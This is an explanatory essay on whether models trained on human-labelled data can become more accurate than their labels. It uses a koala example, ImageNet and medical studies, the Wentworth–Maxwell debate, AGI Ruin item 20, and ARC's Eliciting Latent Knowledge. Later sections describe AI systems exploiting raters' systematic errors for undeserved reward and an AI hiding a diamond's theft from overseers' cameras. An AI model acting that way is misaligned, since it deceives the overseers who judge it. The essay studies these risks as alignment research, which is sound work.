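# Whether a model trained on human-labelled data can become more accurate than its labels

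## The question and the terms it needs

In supervised learning, a form of machine learning, people label a large number of examples with answers, and a computer program adjusts itself until its own answers match. People make mistakes, and the program trains on those too. Whether these mistakes limit how accurate the program can become matters to anyone who builds medical or image-recognition software. It also matters for AI safety, because developers train systems on human judgements, some of which are systematically wrong.

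Suppose a group of people label photographs "koala" or "not koala". They are careful, but they always mistake one kind of soft toy for a koala. A model trained on these photographs and labels may well call the toy a koala too. If it does, either nothing inside the model distinguishes the toy from the animal, or something does and the model still answers "koala" to both.

### Labels, loss and training

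The answer under each photograph is its label. The supervisor is the person, group or other model that produces the labels. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. This one takes a photograph and outputs a probability, p, that the label is "koala".

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the labels. With the usual formula, cross-entropy, the loss on a single photograph is −ln p when the label is "koala" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "not koala", where p is the probability the model gives to "koala". The photograph of the soft toy is labelled "koala", so a model that gives "koala" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on it. A model that gives "koala" a probability of 0.1 is much nearer the truth but has a loss of 2.3, because the formula compares the prediction with the label, not with what the photograph shows.

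Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. In each step, the training program computes how the loss on a small batch of examples would change if each parameter rose slightly, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

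Few models are trained from scratch. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, usually prediction of text or images, and it comes before any labels for the task at hand. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of labels or ratings. For example, *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. Its training started from the parameters of a network that could already classify everyday objects in ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A koala classifier pretrained in a similar way might be able to tell fur from plush before it is trained on any "koala" labels.

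### Slips and regular mistakes

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long distinguished two kinds of error. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. For labels, the useful test is whether the mistake can be predicted from the input. A labeller whose finger slips makes a random error, because nothing in the photograph predicts the slip. The soft toy produces a systematic error, because anyone who knows the labellers can predict their label from the photograph.

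Real labels contain plenty of both. Guan and colleagues report that when the same doctor graded the same retinal image twice, the two grades agreed only 70.7% of the time. The image had not changed, so at least some of the disagreement came from something other than the image.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a finer division. They write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

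Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error due to the item, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency and σ_ijt is situational noise such as fatigue. The soft toy belongs under β and the slipped finger under σ. The annotator's tendency falls in between. If one labeller in twenty calls every wombat a koala, and photographs go to labellers at random, a model can learn that about 5% of wombats carry the label "koala". It cannot learn which ones, because the photograph does not show who labelled it.

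The intended concept is what the labels were meant to record, such as "this is a koala". The labelling process is everything that determines which label a photograph gets, including mistakes. ImageNet shows how much the two can differ. Its makers searched the web for pictures of a given class and then asked people whether that class was present. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car", which look plausible until one sees the alternatives. Many pictures also show several objects but have only one label. More than three quarters of the pictures with a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked at random among the correct answers would match the "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time. Two of the leading models of the time matched it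 71.1% of the time, because they had learned which of several correct answers the process tends to record.

*AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the dangers of advanced AI, argues more generally that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors. On this argument, training removes a better theory of koalas wherever a worse one matches the labels better. The ImageNet result supports the premise for one dataset, but the essay's claim is about the best possible predictor, and actual networks may fall well short of that.

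### What "more accurate than the labels" can mean

In the plainest sense, a model is more accurate than its labels if it is right more often than they are. The koala model would have to classify some of the toys as "not koala" while making fewer new mistakes elsewhere than it corrects. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, which requires a model to outperform the best single expert who contributed to its data.

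A representation can also be accurate. A representation is a pattern in the model's internal activity that carries information about some property of the input. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from that activity. If a probe distinguishes toys from animals with few mistakes, the information is available inside the model, regardless of what the model answers.

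The claim may instead be about behaviour, meaning that the accurate representation determines what the model does. If so, changing the internal pattern from "toy" to "animal" would change the answer, and the model would classify unfamiliar photographs by whether they show an animal, even where a labeller would write something else.

A model can represent the right concept internally and still give answers no better than its labels. Suppose pretraining has left the koala model with distinct internal patterns for fur and plush, and fine-tuning then connects both to the output "koala". Its answers repeat all the labellers' mistakes, yet a probe of its internal patterns would separate the toys from the animals almost perfectly. A model can also give more accurate answers than its labels without representing the right concept. If nearly all the real koalas sit among eucalyptus leaves and the toys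 lie on beds, a model that responds to leaves will beat the labels on similar photographs but fail on a koala at the vet's.

Something like the gap between representation and answer occurs in real language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model picked the wrong candidate from about fifty, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise recovers correct answers to sums that the model gets wrong, but cautions that the probe may have learned to do the arithmetic itself from the two numbers. A koala probe would raise the same doubt, because it might make the distinction by combining traces of texture that the model never combines. Neither experiment depends on faulty labels, so although they bear on whether a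 model's output can differ from the information it holds, they don't show that accurate knowledge survives training on mistakes.

### How anyone could tell

Suppose 1,000 test photographs include 50 of the soft toy, all wrongly labelled "koala", and every other label is right. Three models might then score as follows.

| The model's answers | Agreement with the labels | Correct about the animal |
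|---|---|---|
| Right on every photograph | 95% | 100% |
| Identical to the labels | 100% | 95% |
| Identical to the labels, except for 50 real koalas missed | 95% | 90% |

Scored only against the labels, the perfect model would tie with the worst of the three and rank below the one that copies the labellers. Telling them apart requires a reference more accurate than the labels.

In medicine that can be a later outcome, such as whether the patient lost their sight, or a panel's adjudicated diagnosis. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. Single specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse retinopathy. A majority vote of the three caught 88%,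 and the rest were found only in discussion. Some of the mistakes were similar to the soft toy example. Dust and lens flaws leave specks that resemble microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early disease, and the same flaw appears in many images. Such artefacts accounted for 20% of the errors in the majority vote of a separate group of ophthalmologists.

The choice of reference also affected how much the model appeared to benefit from sharper images. When the researchers scored its detection of mild or worse disease against the specialists' majority vote, sharper images brought only a slight gain. Against the adjudicated grades, they raised the area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one) from 0.952 to 0.984. Even against the adjudicated grades, the model's five-level grading was only about as good as that of individual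 doctors.

Chess provides a reference that doesn't depend on the supervisors' opinions, because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the next move in games between amateurs, and had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at levels whose ratings they had calibrated. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500 when they nearly always played their most probable move. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain.

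For photographs, the usual way to get a more accurate reference is to label them again with more care. Beyer and colleagues did this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Judged by the new labels, the best models of 2020 were right more often than the original labels. In the plainest sense, these models were more accurate than their supervision, though several had also learned quirks of the labelling process. However, for about half the images, all six models that proposed candidate labels agreed with the original label, and the researchers kept it without rechecking. Any error shared by the original labels and all six models, such as a soft toy would produce, would therefore have remained in the new labels.

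References can also disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared those labels with a newer relabelling in which annotators started from scratch. About 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the newer relabelling and 15.7% according to the older one, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. A small margin over the labels is therefore weak evidence that a model is more accurate than they are, unless the margin holds under more than one reference.

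Without such a reference, we can only measure agreement with the labels, which can understate or overstate a model's accuracy. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that if annotators cannot tell two dog breeds apart, a model that identifies the breeds perfectly will score no better than chance on their labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate. A model that scored much higher than that against the labels would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. The 97.1% estimate rests on one listener's judgement of 197 clips, three of which the listener got wrong.

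Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, show that label errors can change how models rank. They scored 34 models against both the original and the corrected labels, using only the ImageNet images whose labels reviewers had corrected. With the corrected labels, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. Part of the reversal may be an artefact, because ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as ResNet-18, helped the researchers find the suspect labels and suggested the corrections. Over the whole test set, where few images had their labels corrected, the ranking was largely unchanged.

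### The answer key and the pupil

Chew and colleagues open their paper with the idea that models are only as good as their data, and Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this. Given unlimited data, a model that plays moves in the same proportions as its experts performs exactly as well as the experts do on average, so it cannot beat the best of them. Their chess models exceeded this limit by playing the most probable move instead of reproducing the experts' full range of moves.

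But a pupil who has worked through thousands of answers may notice that a few do not fit with the rest, and conclude that the answer key contains mistakes. Guan and colleagues reject the intuition that a pupil cannot be more accurate than the key. They replaced half the labels in a set of handwritten digits with wrong ones, and a small network trained on these labels misread only 2.29% of new digits, compared with 1.01% when trained on clean labels. Their claim depends on the teacher's errors being random, as they were in this experiment, where a random-number generator produced them.

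People made the errors in ImageNet's labels, and the evidence from ImageNet supports both intuitions. Guo collected the 1,892 validation images on which all 66 classifiers in one group, each trained on ImageNet's labels, disagreed with the official label. Of the images whose status the newer relabelling could settle, 61% had a wrong label. For 71%, at least one classifier named something that really was in the picture. But it follows from Guo's figures that the mislabelled images in this set are only about a fifth of all the mislabelled ones. On the other four fifths, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the people who labelled the image.

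## The argument that training removes a better theory

A classifier that repeats its labellers' mistakes may never have learned anything better, or training may have removed a more accurate theory because the mistaken one predicted the labels better. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), argued in 2020 that the second will eventually happen to any system that keeps getting better at prediction. He made the argument in the comments on his own essay about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, during a long exchange with John Maxwell, a reader who disagreed. They used the koala as their example.

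### The animal and the label

Wentworth claimed that a large model will probably contain some concept of human values, but that developers will struggle to locate it. Maxwell replied that they already do something similar with transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned on one task to learn another. Suppose a network can tell many animals apart but has never seen a marsupial. It already has internal components that would help to characterise a koala, and training on labelled marsupials will teach it the rest. Maxwell thought the concept of human values might be harder to locate than the concept of a koala, but only as a matter of degree.

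Wentworth largely agreed, and said that his worry therefore applied to koalas too. A network that sorts marsupials correctly could be using the concept "physical process which generates the label koala" instead of the concept "koala". That process includes the camera and the labeller's eyesight and habits as well as the animal. The two concepts give the same answer for almost every photograph, but they differ on the soft toy, where only the labelling process predicts what the labeller will write.

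The loss can be much lower for a model that predicts the labellers' answers than for one that predicts the animal actually shown. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 training photographs show the toy, all labelled "koala", and every other label is right. If both models give 99% probability to their answers, the average loss is about 0.01 for the model that predicts the labellers' answers and about 0.24 for the one that predicts the animal.

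The gradient steps are just as lopsided. On a photograph labelled "koala", the push on the raw score from which the model computes p is proportional to 1 − p. For the model that goes by the animal, 1 − p is 0.01 on a real koala and 0.99 on the toy. Each photograph of the toy therefore pushes the model towards the mistake about a hundred times as hard as a photograph of a real koala pushes it the right way.

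Wentworth argued that a network would use the concept "koala" because modelling the animal takes less computation than modelling the people who write the labels. A limited network therefore models the animal, despite some loss on the toys. Once it has enough computation to model the labellers, it switches to that better predictor. He thought transfer learning doesn't prevent this, because a network can use the same reusable components to predict what a labeller will write.

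### A reasoner with unlimited computing power

To show where this leads, Wentworth imagined an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs on low-level physics. It starts with a huge set of hypotheses about how the particles in the world are arranged and how they move, each with some initial probability. When data D arrive, it revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)

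Probability shifts towards the hypotheses that gave the data a high probability. After enough photographs and labels, nearly all of it is on hypotheses in which light bounces off the toy into a camera, a screen later sends a similar pattern of light into a labeller's eye, and the resulting nerve signals lead the labeller to click "koala".

No possible predictor would do better on the labels than the physics reasoner. It doesn't have to treat "koala" as a unit, because it predicts the labeller's click by following the particles. Wentworth inferred that any method that keeps approaching the best possible prediction must eventually behave like this reasoner. When Maxwell asked for a standard reference for the claim that simple alignment methods are bound to fail at some point, Wentworth said there wasn't one, because asking what the physics reasoner would do makes the argument in one sentence.

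Nobody could run such a calculation, and Wentworth did not suggest that current networks come close. They have to rely on abstractions, and he thought "koala", or even "human values", would probably be a natural one to use in a wide range of training set-ups. He worried that nobody knows where that range ends. He compared the problem to a wooden truss bridge design that works for short spans but is certain to fail at some greater length nobody has worked out. He also conceded that he had not separated the question of whether a method works on a weak system from whether it keeps working as systems grow, which was his main concern.

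This concession makes the argument hard to test. Because the claim is about the limit, the ImageNet models that were right more often than their labels are not evidence against it. The claim also does not include a rate at which networks approach the limit, so we can infer little from it about any network that someone might build.

The physics reasoner is also a poor guide to when the trouble begins. To copy the labellers' treatment of the toy, a network doesn't need to simulate anyone's nerves. It needs a rule like "koalas, and also that toy", which a fairly small network could learn. Other mistakes might depend on such a tangle of lighting, fatigue and half-remembered examples that no practical network would ever learn them. So the threshold Wentworth worried about may differ from one mistake to the next, and for simple mistakes today's networks may already be past it. (Description lengths,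 which measure how much information it takes to state a rule, make this trade-off exact.)

### Ties, held-back labels and many models

Maxwell objected that the loss need not favour the labelling process. If two models classify every koala correctly, and the loss counts only wrong classifications, their losses are equal. To choose between them, he proposed active learning, in which developers find the inputs where candidate models disagree and ask people to label those. Failing that, a system could be conservative and act only where all its notions of "koala" agree.

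He is right about a training set that contains no toys. Both models fit such a set perfectly, so the labels don't determine which one training will produce. But active learning would then select the toy for labelling, because the two models disagree about it, and the labellers would call it a koala. That label would favour the model that makes the same mistake. To favour the other model, developers would have to ask someone who can tell the toy from a real koala.

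Maxwell also wondered whether Wentworth was describing the familiar statistical trade-off between a model too rigid to fit the data and one so flexible that it fits the noise. The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which some of the labelled examples are held back and the model that best predicts their labels is chosen. Wentworth answered that his trade-off was between accuracy and computation, and that the physics reasoner does not have to balance rigidity against flexibility. In the koala case, cross-validation would make things worse, because the same people labelled the held-back photographs and the test would favour the model that copies their labelling.

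Maxwell's broadest proposal was to keep diverse models that all seem to fit the data. He saw no reason to build a system that discards its abstract concept of a koala once it can do physics. He suggested that people have several ways of knowing what a sandwich is, and that this is why someone can offer a definition and then reject what it implies about a particular snack. Wentworth thought the example showed only that people define their own concepts badly.

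His main reply was that keeping many models helps if the data leave open what the developers are asking for, since one of the models may be the one they want. Here, he said, "the data fully determines what we're asking for". The labels specify "what these labellers call a koala", which is a proxy for the animal and sometimes differs from it. Because the toys are labelled wrongly, a model that is right about them does not fit the labels and never enters the collection.

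"Fully determines" is too strong for any finite set of photographs. A thousand pictures don't settle what to answer about a picture unlike all of them, and Maxwell's collection would be useful in that case, if only because disagreement among the models would warn the user. Wentworth is right about the toys, though. Developers could keep the accurate model by also keeping others that fit the labels slightly less well than the best one, but these would include many bad models. They would then need some other criterion for whether the system is working, as Wentworth said of any approach that doesn't simply maximise predictive power.

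### Yudkowsky's item 20

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in 2022, as item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, the list of dangers published by MIRI. His premise is that human raters make regular errors that can be described compactly. Compactness matters because a learner can only reuse a mistake that has a pattern. A hundred slips of the finger can only be described by listing the hundred photographs. The rule "they call this toy a koala" covers every photograph of the toy, including those nobody has labelled yet, so a model that learns it will predict future labels better.

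Item 20 then makes two claims that are easy to confuse. One is about prediction, and says that the best explanation of human answers also predicts their systematic errors. This could be true of a koala classifier that has no goals and only sorts photographs, and the result would be some mislabelled photographs of toys.

The other claim is about maximisation. Yudkowsky writes that if a system perfectly learns and perfectly maximises whatever the rewards from human operators refer to, "that kills them". This requires a system that chooses its outputs to raise its reward and is powerful enough to reach outcomes its operators never considered. The claim about prediction is relevant because a system that can predict which cases fool the raters can identify where it would get undeserved high scores, but it would still have to seek those scores.

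In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre and Wentworth (2023) debated what item 20 means. Wentworth pointed out that the item is conditional, and that it is compatible with a world in which someone trains an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, asks it for more happy people, and gets them. Item 20 describes what follows if a system optimises hard for the ratings, but leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. Yudkowsky himself doubts that training reliably gives a system the target its designers specified. In item 16 he argues that even hard training on an exact loss function doesn't create a system that keeps pursuing that function in new surroundings.

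The claim about prediction also does not establish what a particular learner will find. Yudkowsky calls it a fact about the environment, not about the optimiser, meaning that it holds whatever kind of learner one builds, so a best explanation can exist without any given training run reaching it.

Specialists who have considered item 20 tend to accept its premise about raters but are less sure of the consequences. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight members of DeepMind's alignment team. One mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit the remaining errors. Another accepted the literal statement but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.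 The team's summary of item 20 included only the sentence about systematic errors, and some members responded to the summaries instead of the original text. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the premise than for either claim Yudkowsky bases on it.

### The four premises

Stripped of physics and of lethal outcomes, Wentworth and Yudkowsky share an argument about prediction with four premises:

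1. The labels contain systematic errors on the training data.
2. Training reaches the predictor with the lowest loss, out of those the learner can represent.
3. The learner can represent the labelling process, including its mistakes.
4. Nothing else in training rewards the accurate concept.

The conclusion is that the model's answers will follow the labelling process wherever it differs from the intended concept. To see why, let q be the proportion of the time that labellers would write "koala" on a given photograph, and p the probability the model gives to "koala". The expected cross-entropy loss on that photograph splits into two parts:

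expected loss = H(q) + D(q, p)

H(q), the entropy of the labels, is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). It measures how unpredictable the labels are, and no model can reduce it. D(q, p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It measures the mismatch between the model's probability and the labellers' behaviour, and is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

The labellers always mistake the toy for a koala, so q is 1 and the loss is lowest when p is also 1. A learner that can represent the labelling process can set p to 1 on the toys without losing accuracy elsewhere. If training finds the lowest loss and nothing favours a different answer, the model will call the toy a koala.

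Each premise is necessary, and the argument fails in a different way without it.

If labellers make only occasional random mistakes, their most common answer is the correct one, and the best predictor of their labels will also give that answer the highest probability.

If training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, the model may have learned to recognise koalas but not yet learned the exception for the toy. Its answers would then be more accurate than the labels, although further training on the same labels would make its answers worse.

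If the learner cannot represent the labelling process, perhaps because the mistake depends on details that a small network cannot detect, it has to use the best substitute it can represent. That substitute may be the concept "koala".

Training may also include something else that rewards the accurate concept, such as a second set of photographs labelled by a zoologist. Calling the toy a koala then lowers the loss on the first set but raises it on the zoologist's. If the zoologist's labels have enough weight, the accurate answer gives the lower total loss.

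These failures mean that faulty labels don't necessarily lead to faulty answers, but none of them guarantees an accurate model. A network too small to learn the labellers' habits may also be too small to learn what a koala is, and training that ends early may end before the model has learned much.

Tyre and Wentworth discussed a case in which the premise about errors fails completely because the raters are omniscient. Tyre suggested that the problem would then disappear. Wentworth roughly agreed, but added that training would leave open whether the AI ends up wanting happy people or wanting ratings that indicate happy people, since the two would always coincide during training. Perfect labels don't break this tie, which Maxwell had described in 2020, and the two could still diverge after training.

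Tyre also questioned whether training reaches the lowest loss. He argued that early in training, a system has no detailed model of the people rating it, so it could first learn simpler lessons such as "don't hurt the humans". Wentworth replied that humans are a mixture of built-in urges and general-purpose planning, and that he expected urges to matter less in an AI, though this would depend on how it became powerful. Tyre was still unconvinced about the early stages, but thought that with enough training the simpler lessons might well disappear, unless the system lacked the computing power to do without them. For the koala model, his point would be that the order of learning matters. A network might learn "koala" from most of the photographs before it learned anything about the toy, and a developer who stopped training at the right moment could keep the benefit.

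### Unused or erased

Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about the model's answers. The loss depends on the probability that the model outputs, so two networks with identical outputs have the same loss even if they work differently inside. A network with separate patterns for fur and plush, both connected to the answer "koala", still contains the better theory and uses it as part of a rule that also covers toys. In a network that responds to anything grey with round ears, the better theory is gone or never formed.

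Wentworth has described both possibilities. In 2020 he wrote that a system optimised purely for prediction would discard its abstract concepts once it could do low-level physics. He also held that a physical model of some humans contains all the information about their values, embedded in the detail. By the same reasoning, the ideal reasoner's simulation would include the toy's stuffing, and someone who knew where to look could tell that the toy was not a koala. But the reasoner would have no convenient internal variable for "koala".

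By 2023, discussing happiness with Tyre, he treated having a concept and acting on it as separate questions. He guessed that a trained AI would organise some of its thinking around a roughly human concept of happiness, but that its planning would not aim at that concept, because wherever happiness and high ratings differed in training, aiming at the ratings would earn more reward. On this view, the better theory survives, but something else determines what the system does. Similarly, a model that predicts what a human would say, even where the human is wrong, could still represent the correct answer.

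The mathematics of training gives some reason to think that an unused pattern can survive. A gradient step changes a parameter only if a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Suppose the koala network still has an internal pattern that separates fur from plush, but the pattern no longer affects the answer. The slope of the loss is then zero for any parameter that serves only this pattern, so a plain gradient step leaves that parameter unchanged. Something else would have to erase the pattern, such as a penalty that shrinks every parameter a little at each step, or another task that uses the same parameters.

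## When a simpler theory loses to one that fits the labels better

The rule "koalas, and also that toy" is longer than the rule "koalas", so a learner that favours short rules starts out closer to the accurate one. But every photograph of the toy labelled as a koala counts against the accurate rule. Which rule the learner ends up with depends on how much longer the inaccurate rule is, how often the mistake occurs and how many labels there are.

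### Measuring theories in bits

Minimum description length, a principle that the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, puts the length of a theory and the cost of its mistakes on one scale. Suppose Ann wants to send a set of labels to Bob, who already has the photographs. She can send him a theory of how to label them, followed by the corrections he needs to turn the theory's answers into the actual labels. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

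total length = L(T) + L(D | T)

L(T) is the number of bits needed to state the theory T, and L(D | T) is the number needed to change T's answers to match the labels D. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

Suppose the accurate theory of koalas takes 200 bits to state. A model of the labelling process takes 1,200, because it has to describe the labellers' habits as well as the animal. The labellers are wrong about 5% of the photographs. If Bob has the accurate theory and knows the error rate, but can't tell which labels are wrong, the corrections take an average of

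−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits per label

This is the entropy from the loss formula, measured in bits.

Whether the longer theory saves those bits depends on how predictable the mistakes are. If anyone who knows the labellers could predict every mistake, the model of the labelling process needs no corrections. It takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.286 bits per label, so it gives the shorter message after about 3,500 labels. If the mistakes are random, knowing the labellers doesn't help Bob find them. Corrections then take 0.286 bits per label under either theory, and the accurate theory's message stays 1,000 bits shorter however many labels there are.

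| Number of labels | Accurate theory | Model of the labelling process, predictable errors | Model of the labelling process, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 486 bits | 1,200 bits | 1,486 bits |
| 3,500 | 1,202 bits | 1,200 bits | 2,202 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,064 bits | 1,200 bits | 4,064 bits |

Real labels contain a mixture of systematic and random errors. If half the errors were toys and the other half were slips of the finger on other photographs, the model of the labelling process would save only about 0.12 bits per label, and the crossover would come at about 8,400 labels. The crossover also comes later when mistakes are rare. If the toy were the only mistake and appeared in one photograph in a thousand, the crossover would come at about 88,000 labels. Only 88 of those would be toys, compared with 175 mistakes in the original example, because it takes more bits to specify a rare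 mistake than a common one.

Pretraining can make the crossover happen with far fewer labels. A model pretrained on human writing may already contain most of a description of how people see and name animals. If that reduces the extra information needed to model the labellers from 1,000 bits to 100, the crossover falls to about 350 labels.

The same sum applies to the ideal reasoner that Wentworth described to Maxwell. If the initial probability of each theory is proportional to 2 to the power −L(T), the theory with the shortest message is also the most probable given the data. A preference for simple theories therefore gives the accurate theory an advantage of fixed size, which enough predictable errors in the labels will always outweigh.

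A real network doesn't do this sum, because its loss corresponds to L(D | T) and an ordinary training program doesn't calculate L(T). Instead, the network has an inductive bias, a tendency to end up with some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Developers can push this bias towards simplicity, for example by penalising large parameters, but nobody can say how many bits "koala" takes in a given network. The example therefore shows what moves the crossover, but not where it lies for a real classifier. The figures of 200 and 1,200 bits also depend on the language used to write the theories down, and a different language could reverse their order.

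### Reasoning about the labeller or as the labeller does

What counts as simple can also affect what a classifier learns. A classifier could reason about the human, using a model of the person who writes the labels to predict what that person will write. It could instead reason as the human does, going through roughly the same steps from picture to answer.

A classifier that reasons about the labellers and one that reasons as they do would both label the toy a koala, if people make that mistake because of how the toy looks. They would differ if something else interfered with the labelling. Suppose the labellers moved to an office with a faulty monitor that makes wombats look like koalas. The first classifier, if it had evidence of the move, would start to predict "koala" for wombats. The second would still predict "not koala", because it reasons from the original photograph.

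A search for short programs may favour the classifier that reasons about the human, while a search for small circuits is more likely to favour the one that reasons as the human does. A short program can run for a long time, so it could state a few general laws, simulate a world that contains labellers, and read off what they click, much as Wentworth's physics reasoner does. A circuit's size limits how many operations it can carry out. A circuit that models a labeller thinking about fur has to do that thinking as well as the modelling, so it would be smaller without the labeller.

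A network that produces its answer in a single pass is more like a circuit, because its size fixes the number of operations. A language model that first writes out a long chain of reasoning can use the same parameters many times, which makes it a little more like a program. This comparison is rough because gradient descent doesn't search for the shortest program or the smallest circuit. Both classifiers also depend on what the labeller can work out. A model that has learned about the world from something other than labels could base its answers on that better source, if training made it do so.

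### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, has studied how to train a model to answer from what it has learned about the world instead of from what people would conclude. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has cameras, and an AI operates its many moving parts because they are too complicated for people.

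This AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part of the system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But some sequences would produce a reassuring video while the diamond disappears, for example by putting a screen in front of the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the screen into account somewhere in its calculations, even though nobody watching the video could see the screen.

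ARC asks how to get that information out. The obvious method is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's internal calculations and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, so they train the reporter on simple scenes, perhaps ones where a much weaker AI operates the vault. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly about scenes they don't understand.

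To see what the reporter might learn, the report assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as "the diamond is in the room", with probabilities that link each variable to the ones it depends on. The predictor's variables may be very different from ours. It might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is.

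ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables and then reads off the answer. In this case, it does the conversion by searching the points in space until it finds the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a screen hides the theft, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

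A careful person labels only scenes that people can understand, and on those scenes the person's conclusion matches what happened. A reporter that states what happened and one that simulates the person's conclusion therefore give the same answers in training and have the same loss. If the person does make a mistake, the simulator copies it and has the lower loss.

Perfect labels make L(D | T) equal for both reporters, so the choice depends entirely on L(T). In the koala example, the accurate theory was assumed to be shorter, but in the vault it may not be. If the translator takes 1,200 bits and the simulator 200, the simulator's total description length is 1,000 bits shorter, and adding more perfect labels won't change that.

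### Better labels and a stronger simulator

One response is to find labelled examples on which the two reporters disagree. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer thinks of three others, checks them, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator's label will then match the translator's answer but not the answer of a reporter that copies the observer.

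But a different simulator would match the operator's labels too. It does the best inference it can with the person's concepts, instead of copying the person's limited efforts. In effect, it simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses and so finds number 9. It goes wrong only where the predictor has also missed the trick, and the translator goes wrong there too. So the translator fits none of the operator's labels better than this simulator does.

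The stronger simulator and the translator would still give different answers later. The vault's AI might find an attack that depends on a property of transistors that no human knows about. Even the most careful inference with human concepts would not reveal the attack, so the simulator would answer that the diamond was safe, while the translator would report the theft.

The stronger simulator is more accurate than any single person watching the vault, but it still doesn't use better information in the same network. A model trained on human labels can therefore correct its supervisors' careless mistakes and still be limited by their concepts.

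ARC also considers using AI assistants to teach the labellers new concepts before they label anything. This would let them label more cases correctly, but the same problem would return beyond those cases if the predictor has learned something the assistants can't explain. ARC sees no guarantee that the assistants could explain everything the predictor has learned, because a program that can do so might take much more compute to train than the predictor itself.

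### Penalties on the simulator

If both reporters fit every label equally well, training could still favour the translator by penalising some feature of the simulator. ARC tests such proposals through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker can defeat it by finding a single conceivable case where it fails.

A penalty on complexity can favour the translator, which needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the person's, over the simulator, which needs a complete model of how a person thinks. But the penalty may fail in ARC's counterexample, where the predictor reasons in far more detail than people do. The dictionary may then have to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to a diamond, and each extra layer can make it longer. The simulator doesn't grow with the predictor because it depends only on the model of the person.

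The report gives an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. In the example, people living in that world can see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or drift across the grid, while the predictor tracks every cell. To report that an object is present, the translator has to store the object's whole pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the object behaves, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", and that description grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the penalty on complexity favours the simulator.

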